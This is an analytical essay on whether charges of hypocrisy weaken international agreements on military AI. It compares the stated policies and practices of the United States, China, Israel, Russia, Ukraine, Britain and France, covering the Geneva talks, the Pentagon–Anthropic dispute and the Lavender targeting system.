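# Perceived hypocrisy and the prospects for international limits on military AI

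## What counts as hypocrisy in arms diplomacy

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan operations, find targets and, in some weapons, carry out an attack without a person choosing the target. Governments have discussed limits on parts of it since 2014, mostly in Geneva, and by late 2026 they had produced several sets of principles but no treaty. Many of the governments that endorsed principles were meanwhile buying and fielding the systems, and critics, including rival governments, accused them of insincerity.

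Scholars and diplomats disagree about how much accusations of hypocrisy matter. The accusations might make it harder to reach a restraint agreement, meaning any shared limit on developing, holding or using a weapon, whether a binding treaty or a political pledge. Or they might only give a respectable excuse to governments that had already decided to stay out. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "hypocrisy" loosely, for at least four different complaints.

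### Four complaints under one name

Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, starts from the ordinary meaning of hypocrisy, a gap between the standard someone proclaims and what that person does. Millar draws on the political scientist Martha Finnemore, who adds that the words must be claims of moral value or virtue. A defence ministry that promises a new drone by spring and delivers it in autumn has broken its word, but nobody would call it hypocritical. A ministry that proclaims a duty to spare civilians and then ignores that duty itself is hypocritical in this strict sense, because it pretended to be better than it was. The Soviet Union is a very clear example. It joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and acted as one of the treaty's three official custodians while running a vast secret biological weapons programme,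 which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

A government has a double standard when it applies a rule strictly to rivals and leniently to itself or its friends. It need not have broken the rule itself. When Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, the United States, which then leaned towards Iraq, protested but kept supporting Iraq. When Syria, whose government the United States opposed, used gas in the 2010s, the United States launched missile strikes.

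An unequal rule openly gives some states rights that it denies to others. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may hold nuclear weapons and all other members may not. This is arguably unfair, but the inequality is explicit in the treaty.

Finally, open refusal is the public rejection of a standard. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons and argue that existing law is enough. They may be wrong about the law, and their refusal may do great harm, but a government does not break a promise by ignoring a standard it openly rejected.

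Critics call all of this hypocrisy partly because even scholars use the word loosely; Millar's own definition includes double standards. The word also provokes a response. A nuclear power that publicly defends an unequal treaty feels little embarrassment when someone calls the treaty unequal, but it will usually answer a charge of bad faith. The categories also overlap in practice. In the same unequal treaty, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, so a critic can accuse them of hypocrisy over that promise and also object to the inequality. The United States openly refuses a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has also published principles for using them responsibly and may be hypocritical about those. To a weaker state, all four categories feel much the same, because in each the strong do what others may not.

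Distinguishing hypocrisy, double standards and unequal rules matters because each has a different remedy. A government can end its hypocrisy by keeping its promise or by withdrawing it, but withdrawing it does nothing for the people being bombed. It can end a double standard by holding its friends to the same standard as its enemies. An unequal rule has to be rewritten, because it stays unequal even when governments behave well.

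A charge of hypocrisy also constrains the person who makes it because, as Finnemore argued, it is hard to accuse someone of betraying a principle without implying that the principle is worth keeping. Millar concludes that the accusation makes sense only from someone who accepts the principle and the wider order it belongs to, so it suits critics who want reform better than those who want to overturn the system. The accusation also shifts the argument from whether a rule is good to whether a particular state is consistent. Governments can still use the charge insincerely. Whataboutism, which means answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own similar conduct, can be accurate and still be an evasion.

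### Why belief matters apart from truth

Governments act on what they believe others are doing, and in military matters they can seldom check. A false accusation can therefore do damage, while a real breach may do none until it is discovered.

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe how this affects norms, the shared expectations about how states ought to behave, whether or not they are written into law. A government deciding whether to adopt a norm considers which states have already adopted it and whether it sees them as partners or possible foes. Some governments adopt a norm for the sake of reputation, or to join discussions with other states, without changing their conduct, a practice Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling". Secrecy then makes it harder to verify whether a state keeps a commitment.

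A state's claims about its military AI are harder to check than its claims about missile silos or warships. Whether a drone waits for its operator's approval before striking may depend on a software setting, and two drones with opposite settings can look identical from outside. An observer who knows that norm signalling happens and cannot check a government's claims has some reason to doubt them, even if the government is sincere. Suppose one state wrongly believes that its rival has dropped human approval, and so drops its own. The rival's intelligence service notices and the rival does the same, which makes the false belief true. Sweijs and Romansky do not think secrecy makes verification hopeless, and point to technical measures, confidence-building between states and open-source reporting as partial substitutes for inspection.

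### Four ways to measure the damage

A charge of hypocrisy harms an agreement if it keeps states from joining, weakens the text, reduces compliance, or leads members to leave.

Joining means ratifying a treaty or endorsing a pledge. A state that has not joined (a non-party) matters more if it has the weapon or could soon build it. A text is stronger if it is binding, forbids things rather than merely recommending care, and is specific enough for anyone to recognise a breach. Negotiators can weaken a text without rejecting it. For example, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what delegates cut from a report on autonomous weapons that September, including every reference to predictability and traceability.

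Compliance is the hardest of the four to observe, and a state can belong to a treaty while violating it. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention and its worst known violator. Withdrawal is easier to observe because a government normally leaves a treaty on a known date and gives its reasons, though these may not be the real ones.

That last difficulty affects all four outcomes. A government may cite another's hypocrisy as its reason for staying out of a treaty it would not have joined anyway. Better evidence comes from governments with little at stake militarily, or from a change of course that comes soon after a revelation and has no obvious security motive. Such cases are uncommon.

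### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments argued for about a decade over a more exact definition. On 4 September 2026 an expert group of states in Geneva agreed on a working definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operator.

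The definition depends heavily on the word "capable". In a session transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that neither the designers' purpose nor the system's main function determines whether it is covered. If soldiers specify only a class of targets and the system picks the individual objects, it still falls under the definition. On that reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode presumably counts even if its crews normally leave the mode off. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), sees the final wording as widening the definition further. Earlier drafts required the components to form a functionally integrated whole, while the final wording requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, a sensor might then count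 as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed data to one. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old.

Disputes over how to define autonomous weapons affect which states look hypocritical. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace these disputes to states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out. India, Japan and Singapore, for example, wanted the definition to require that a system identify targets as well as select and engage them, because they were concerned that a looser definition would include guided missiles. A government using a narrow definition can therefore honestly deny having autonomous weapons, while critics using a broader one will think it is lying.

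A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human who formally decides. It might analyze drone footage and phone records and give an officer a ranked list of buildings. Because the officer approves the strike, the system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however much of the work the software did. An officer with several hours and independent intelligence can exercise judgment, but one with a few seconds and a long queue may be doing little more than clicking, and the record shows an approval in both cases. Governments and other bodies that sent their views to the UN Secretary-General for a 2025 report named the shrinking time for targeting decisions among the main dangers of military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. So a government can keep a promise never to field autonomous weapons and still face accusations of hypocrisy over its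 targeting software.

### Where governments negotiate

Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI by 2024. Most of the diplomacy takes place in four forums, which reach decisions in different ways.

The oldest is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 Geneva treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). It is a framework convention, with the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, set out in five separate protocols. A sixth could cover autonomous weapons and would bind the states that accepted it. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts, in which delegations speak for their governments. The group reports to the parties, who hold a larger Review Conference every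 five years.

The group and the parties both act by consensus, so in practice any one government can block a decision. On its own, the group can produce only reports and recommendations. It agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 and, in September 2026, on a set of elements for an instrument whose legal nature its members left open. This kind of consensus can hide a good deal of disagreement. Türkiye, for example, offered to join it on the understanding, which it put on record, that the elements created no new legal obligations. Turning the elements into a protocol is up to the parties. At the Review Conference in November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

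In the UN General Assembly, every member state has a vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over any government's objection. Resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but the Assembly can request reports, order consultations, such as those on autonomous weapons held in New York in May 2025, and open treaty negotiations if enough members want them. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. The agenda is also wider than in Geneva, where delegates concentrate on the law of armed conflict. Bruun and colleagues note that delegates in New York could also take up police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of such weapons to armed groups. Like-minded states can also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

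The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits cover all military AI, including decision-support systems, and produce non-binding texts that governments can choose to endorse. The first summit set up an independent commission, which published its guidance in 2025.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy works in a similar way, except that one government took the lead. The US State Department proposed it in February 2023 and issued a further version that November, and other states can add their names. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes a long-standing American preference for statements that apply existing law over new binding agreements, and the declaration fits that preference.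 Sweijs and Romansky report complaints that neither the declaration nor the first REAIM text defines "responsible". A pledge that vague is easy to sign and easy to accuse someone of breaking, but the accusation is nearly impossible to prove or refute.

The effect of a hypocrisy accusation depends on the forum's decision rule. In the CCW, a single government with a grievance or a pretext can hold up everyone else. In the General Assembly, the same government would lose the vote and could at most decline to join what follows. In REAIM or the Political Declaration, its absence would mean one fewer signature.

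Observers of arms control hold three main views on how much a charge of hypocrisy matters. One is that hypocrisy weakens agreements, because governments will not accept or keep limits that they see the sponsors ignoring. Another is that security interests determine whether governments accept limits, and that the charge is mostly a pretext for choices they have made on other grounds. The third is that even imperfectly kept promises can build norms, because critics can hold a government to what it has promised in public.

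## What governments say about military AI and what they do

The three views disagree about what hypocrisy does to an agreement, but all three depend on how much hypocrisy there is, which varies widely between governments. Some of the states that critics accuse most often have promised so little that they could hardly break a promise, while others have made extensive promises about systems that no outsider can inspect.

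### The United States

The United States has published a lot of policy on military AI, so critics can compare its actions with its stated policy more easily than they can for most governments. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes letting people detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply to decision-support software as well as weapons, but they are short and general, and only the Pentagon can see whether its staff follow them.

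The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every strike, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 working paper, which Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) quote in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, American diplomats called the phrase "a flexible term" and said that no single level of judgment suits every situation. They offered Phalanx and Aegis as models. These naval air-defence systems can fire at incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched on the automatic mode. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials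 before development and again before fielding, but Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy at the time, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit "any particular weapon system".

The tone changed on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. In a passage presented as clarifying "Responsible AI", he called for models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. The passage does not mention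 human control. Hegseth neither repealed nor mentioned the 2020 principles, but ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump then gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 itself. No public replacement seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still the public standard. The memorandum was less dismissive of safeguards than Hegseth's strategy. It requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for unlawful surveillance and other abuses. Trump also accused America's competitors of deploying AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

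Some members of Congress are more attached to the old wording. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would make up for any cut in testing or in commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

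Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

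American targeting in Iran has drawn the sharpest criticism. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that US forces were relying on AI as a key tool to speed up their operations there. By August, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) was citing reports that linked this use of AI to serious harm to civilians. Such a link does not show that software chose the wrong target. An officer may have misjudged who was inside a building that the software listed correctly, or the intelligence may have been out of date before any software processed it. Outsiders would need the records of individual strikes to tell these possibilities apart, and the Pentagon does not normally publish them.

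On these facts, the United States is mostly open about refusing new limits. It argues in public that existing law is enough, and it has never promised to put a person in every decision. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger for the 2020 principles, which the Pentagon apparently never withdrew even though it told its staff to treat slowness as the greater danger. Trump could also be accused of double standards, because he complained about competitors in a memorandum that ordered American agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The evidence on policy is strong because officials signed the documents, but the evidence on what American officers do with the software during a strike is much weaker.

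### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of its suppliers, the American company Anthropic, over much the same question that diplomats argue about in Geneva. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". The military was already using Claude in operations. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, says that US forces used it in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though nobody has confirmed how.

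Months of negotiation failed, and in March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found the designation under one of the laws to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down without warning and make an operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront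 enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect at that point.

By then the White House had responded to the dispute with a general policy. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though waivers can last up to a year. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or alter a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval.

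The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Few armed forces would accept a supplier's veto over a tool that soldiers depend on in combat, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. Anthropic's objection was also fairly modest, at least on weapons, where it argued that AI is not yet reliable enough. But the dispute exposed a gap in the Pentagon's position. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress gets to decide what counts as lawful, a decision the Pentagon in practice claimed for itself.

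The episode is better evidence of open refusal than of American bad faith, though foreign critics could easily take it as proof of bad faith. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon broke no promise by declining to rule them out in a contract. Other governments learned that Washington would rather blacklist one of its leading AI companies than sign such a limit, even with a domestic supplier and in a contract it could later renegotiate.

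### China

China says it wants a legal ban on autonomous weapons, which sets it apart from the United States and Russia. The effect of a ban would depend largely on which weapons it covered. In a 2018 position paper, which Bode and colleagues quote at length, China listed five essential features of the weapons it meant. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

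Suppose an army builds a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for tanks, picks one and destroys it without anyone approving the attack. Most people would call this an autonomous weapon, but it falls outside the Chinese definition if the crew can recall it, if it can tell a tank from a bus, or if its software stays fixed after launch. The definition covers only weapons that no general would want, because they would be as dangerous to the general's own side as to the enemy. In 2022 China called weapons with the definition's five features "unacceptable" and added a category of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people keep control and can suspend them at any time.

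Bode and colleagues trace China's support for a ban mainly to fear of American technology. Chinese officials warned that advanced states might use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and a ban would help hold those states back. The researchers, who sat in on the Geneva meetings, saw no great urgency in the Chinese delegation. They also could not find any public Chinese law against developing the weapons.

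Chinese firms and military engineers are working hard on autonomy. China has several loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit. Some, such as the CH-901 and WS-43, can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. Grantland and colleagues describe military engineers training software to coordinate swarms of drones and ground robots. They also describe a combat vehicle, presented by the state-owned firm Norinco in 2025, that uses an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This evidence needs some discounting, since exhibitors at arms fairs have an incentive to exaggerate. Elsa Kania, in a Brookings Institution report that Grantland and colleagues cite, concluded that outsiders cannot judge with much confidence how mature these systems are.

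None of this breaks China's stated standard, because no weapon that China is known to have would meet its definition. The definition is not a double standard either, since it would exempt American weapons just as completely. The fairest complaint is that China takes credit for supporting a ban that would require it to give up nothing. This is a mild form of hypocrisy, close to what Sweijs and Romansky call norm signalling. China's position has become harder to maintain since September 2026, when it let the expert group in Geneva adopt a much wider working definition.

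### Israel

The charge of hypocrisy against Israel concerns decision-support systems. The Israeli army says its analysts must independently examine each proposed target and confirm that an attack would be lawful. It has also publicly praised the speed of its software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a target-generating system had produced a hundred targets a day in Gaza, where analysts used to find about fifty a year.

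In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. By their description, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and in the early weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. A different system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The officers said the army checked a sample by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a suspect entered his family's home, where the army often bombed him. Officers said that in those weeks the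 army would accept fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for one junior militant.

The army denied the central claim. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It also repeated that its directives require analysts to check every target themselves.

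In both accounts, software produces information about suspected militants and a person approves the strike. The accounts differ over whether that person did any real checking. At the officers' figure of twenty seconds per name, one officer working eight-hour shifts could approve 37,000 names in less than a month. If the error rate was 10 per cent, about 3,700 of those names were wrong, and a check of the target's sex would have caught few of them.

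If the officers told the truth, the army was hypocritical in the strict sense, because it professed a standard of individual review and did not apply it. The evidence is moderately strong. Six insiders agreed on specific and damaging details, but they were anonymous, and no court or independent inquiry has tested their claims. Lavender did not fire anything, so it is not evidence of a broken promise about autonomous weapons.

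### Russia and Ukraine

Russia says it supports human control over weapons and that strict compliance with the law of war is its priority. But it opposes any new rule and holds that the forms of control "should be left to the discretion of states". Bode and colleagues point out that its diplomats also contradict themselves. They call autonomous weapons a matter for the future and want existing systems kept out of the talks, yet they cite the performance of existing systems as proof of the benefits of autonomy.

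The best evidence of Russian hypocrisy has little to do with AI. Russian officials claimed to use high-precision weapons only against military targets, and some of these weapons were aimed with the help of targeting systems that reportedly contained AI. On 14 July 2022 Russian missiles hit a residential area of the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia and killed more than twenty civilians. Russia said that it had struck a meeting of military officials. Observers have documented many such violations of the law of war. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore well founded on that law, but Russia openly refuses new rules for autonomous weapons, as the United States does.

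Russia's use of AI in combat has grown. In early 2023, Bode and colleagues reported that observers saw only minimal use of AI by the invading army. By 2025, Grantland and colleagues write, Russia was collecting drone video, strike results and other battlefield data on a large scale, and its units were using programs such as Glaz, which extracts target coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates firing solutions for artillery. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a new Russian strike drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its targets itself. Ukraine has an obvious interest in making this claim, but its specialists had also taken apart the wreckage.

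Ukraine has made fewer formal promises. Its officials usually say that a person approves each attack, but Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so drones that need a pilot until impact often miss. Ukrainian firms therefore sell modules that take over for the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks it, and the drone finishes the attack even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

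A drone of that kind does not choose its target, so most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude it. Some drones may have attacked without a human decision. New Scientist reported in 2023 that drones from the Ukrainian company Saker had done so against Russian forces on a small scale. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was stating without qualification that armies had deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

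No category fits Ukraine well. It was invaded, said it expected to build autonomous drones, and then built some, so it is not pretending to be better than it is. Its Western suppliers are more open to the charge of hypocrisy, because they would be applying a double standard if they condemned Russia for using the same kind of drones that they pay for in Ukraine. The evidence on guidance modules is strong, but evidence of fully independent attacks rests mostly on statements by manufacturers and enemies, and investigators cannot tell from a drone's wreckage which mode it was in.

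### Britain and its European allies

Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This promise once ruled out almost nothing, because in 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could then do. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of other governments. The Ministry of Defence adopted a better standard in 2022, when it rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it has never said exactly how much involvement a given context requires. Another Lords committee concluded in 2023 that the government had not lived up to its aim to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". In 2025 the government accepted a defence review that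 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network to pass targets quickly from any sensor to any weapon.

France is in a similar position. Its defence minister, Florence Parly, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee accepted weapons with partial autonomy, as long as commanders set their limits. Grantland and colleagues report that France then set up a defence AI agency in 2024, signed agreements with the French company Mistral to supply models to the armed forces, and made plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. They warn of errors and over-reliance where standards for testing and oversight are unclear.

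Nobody has yet shown that Britain or France has broken its promises on military AI. Those promises concern full autonomy, while most of their military AI spending goes to decision support and partial autonomy, where they have promised less. They may become hypocrites later if jamming pushes them towards independent drones, as it did Ukraine.

The table sets the governments side by side. The last column describes the public evidence that practice departs from the professed standard.

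| Government | Professed standard | Best-documented practice | Category that fits best | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; existing law is enough | Faster fielding of AI; pressure on a supplier to drop limits | Open refusal; perhaps hypocrisy over the 2020 principles | Strong on policy, weak on strikes |
| China | A ban on weapons that nobody can stop | Loitering munitions and swarm research | Mild hypocrisy: a promise that costs nothing | Strong on the definition, weak on the weapons |
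| Israel | Analysts check every target independently | Very brief checks of Lavender's output, by officers' accounts | Hypocrisy, if the officers are right | Moderate |
| Russia | Strict compliance with the law of war; no new rules | Attacks on civilians; growing use of AI | Hypocrisy over the law; open refusal of new rules | Strong on the law, weak on autonomy |
| Ukraine | A person approves attacks | Drones that finish an attack alone | None clearly | Weak on independent attacks |
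| Britain and France | No fully autonomous weapons | Targeting networks and partial autonomy | None yet | Weak |

### How practice sets its own standard

Bode and colleagues argue that armed forces create norms by what they repeatedly do, whether or not anyone announces a rule, and that looking only for broken promises misses these norms. In their account, the norm that has emerged in this way requires much less of the human operator than official statements suggest.

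Their argument starts with design. Engineers give a weapon a target profile, which describes targets by features such as weight, sound or radar signature, and decide how broad to make it. A broader profile misses fewer enemies but includes more things that are not enemies. Setting its breadth is a moral choice that engineers seldom discuss in public. Designers also decide what the operator does. In many air-defence systems, the operator picks from targets that the computer suggests or has a short time to veto an attack.

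They then use research on human error to set out what an operator needs for meaningful control: a working understanding of how the system reaches its decisions, a good enough picture of the situation, and the capacity to question the machine. In an earlier study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found that crews often lacked these. In a well-known case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a hostile missile. The crew had very little time to judge the computer's classification, and they fired, killing both airmen. Armies kept buying and using such systems, and the authors argue that over the years a reduced human role came to seem normal. They call this an emerging norm, "if not publicly expressed".

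There are reasons to be cautious about this argument. A navy that lets a computer shoot down a missile ten seconds from the ship may see this as an exception forced by lack of time, and would not necessarily accept the same arrangement for bombing houses. The small human role also seems to be a habit rather than a norm, since armies that thought it proper would probably defend it openly, and instead they keep saying that people are in charge. But the argument does explain how a gap can open between what governments say and what they do without anyone lying. Diplomats in Geneva describe a careful human decision in good faith, while engineers and crews have settled on much less human judgment.

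The paper, published in 2023, drew its evidence mostly from machines that shoot at other machines. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, an army has since applied a similarly cursory check to tens of thousands of people, even though the software was supposed to leave more time for thought than a missile attack does. Some official standards have also begun to drop closer to actual practice. Hegseth redefined responsible AI without mentioning human control, which narrowed the gap between what the United States says and what it does without improving its conduct.

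The Senate committee's bill and the wider definition that governments accepted in Geneva go the other way, but AI adoption is moving faster than both. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026) that states are fielding AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any". Horowitz helped write the American directive, and he and Kahn see the problem mainly as one of speed. They argue that armed forces do want to use AI safely, but that UN diplomacy moves slowly and concentrates on restrictions. That explanation is more charitable than hypocrisy, and it may well be right for many smaller militaries.

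### How governments answer the charge

The most common reply is that a human formally decides. The Israeli army said this about Lavender, and manufacturers say it too. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, apparently without direct human control. The maker's chief executive answered that the drone cannot attack "unless an operator pushes the button". No outsider has been able to establish which account is correct. The reply has some merit, because a named officer who approves a strike can be held responsible for it. But approval alone is poor evidence of real judgment. Better evidence would be the share of proposed targets that officers reject and the time they spend on each target. None of the governments discussed here publishes such figures regularly, though a summary would probably reveal little of military value.

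Governments also answer that they obey the law. This fits the American argument that existing law is enough, but it is only a partial answer, because the Pentagon also adopted the 2020 principles and told designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats add that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and a government that believes this can favour autonomous weapons without bad faith. But each government judges its own compliance. Russia also says it obeys the law in Ukraine, which does not help the credibility of other governments that give the same answer.

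The third reply, that the pledge never covered the system in question, is often correct. The Pentagon's directive exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", along with cyber capabilities and mines. Software that ranks targets for an officer is arguably not a weapon, so the American rule on human judgment would not apply to it, even if a bombing follows within minutes. China's five features and Britain's old doctrine allow similar exclusions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the confusion that makes this possible, in which groups use competing definitions and the same term means different things for different weapons.

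Some American specialists want to close the gap in the rewritten directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that once software links the steps from finding a target to striking it, the whole chain should count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, its targeting software would have to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and officials could no longer reply that the directive doesn't cover that software.

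## The case that hypocrisy weakens agreements

A government accused of hypocrisy can often answer that its pledge never covered the software in question. Its own lawyers may accept that answer, but a record of narrow readings does not reassure a foreign government that is deciding whether to sign an agreement and wants to know if its partner will keep the next promise. The argument that hypocrisy weakens agreements starts from this worry. Most of the theory behind this argument concerns the United States after the Cold War, when it was much stronger than any rival and sponsored many of the rules that critics accused it of breaking.

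### Why the strongest state needs others' acceptance

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state without equals so often fails to get its way. Part of the answer is that ruling by force takes constant effort. A dominant state that wants fifty others to give up a weapon could threaten each of them, but it would have to keep threatening. If they come to think the rule is right, most will follow it without threats. But only other states can grant a state legitimacy, meaning acceptance of its power as rightful, so the dominant state has to give up some control to get it. It usually works through institutions, which develop rules and routines that even their founder finds hard to control.

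A dominant state almost inevitably becomes hypocritical, because it proclaims principles to win acceptance, and sooner or later one of them conflicts with something it wants. Finnemore thinks moderate hypocrisy helps, because it lets a government pursue its interests without renouncing its ideals. Too much hypocrisy destroys the acceptance that made the state's power easy to use. It is hard to say how much is too much. Millar reports one test, from the political theorist Richard Price, which separates leaders who break a principle to protect another moral value from those who break it for gain. A government would pass this test if it tolerated an ally's abuses to preserve a peace agreement, but not if it did so to sell the ally aircraft.

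The theory fits military AI only loosely, because no single state dominates the field. If one sponsor loses legitimacy, smaller states can now turn to others, such as the Netherlands, South Korea or China, so one government's hypocrisy may do less harm than it would have in 2008. But any agreement to limit the most advanced systems must include both the United States and China, and each has reason to watch the other's record closely.

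### What exposure adds

By 2013 most experts assumed that the United States hacked Chinese computers. Then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents that proved it. Farrell and Finnemore (2013) argue in *The End of Hypocrisy* that such leaks are dangerous more because they confirm suspicions with documents than because they reveal new information.

Before the leaks, they say, other governments had good reasons to ignore Washington's hypocrisy. Allies benefited from the trade and security that Washington helped provide, and feared that public criticism would push it towards more selfish policies. It could also retaliate against critics. Rivals such as China and Russia did complain, but few people saw them as moral authorities. Once the documents were public, allies could no longer pretend not to know, and rivals that kept quiet looked weak.

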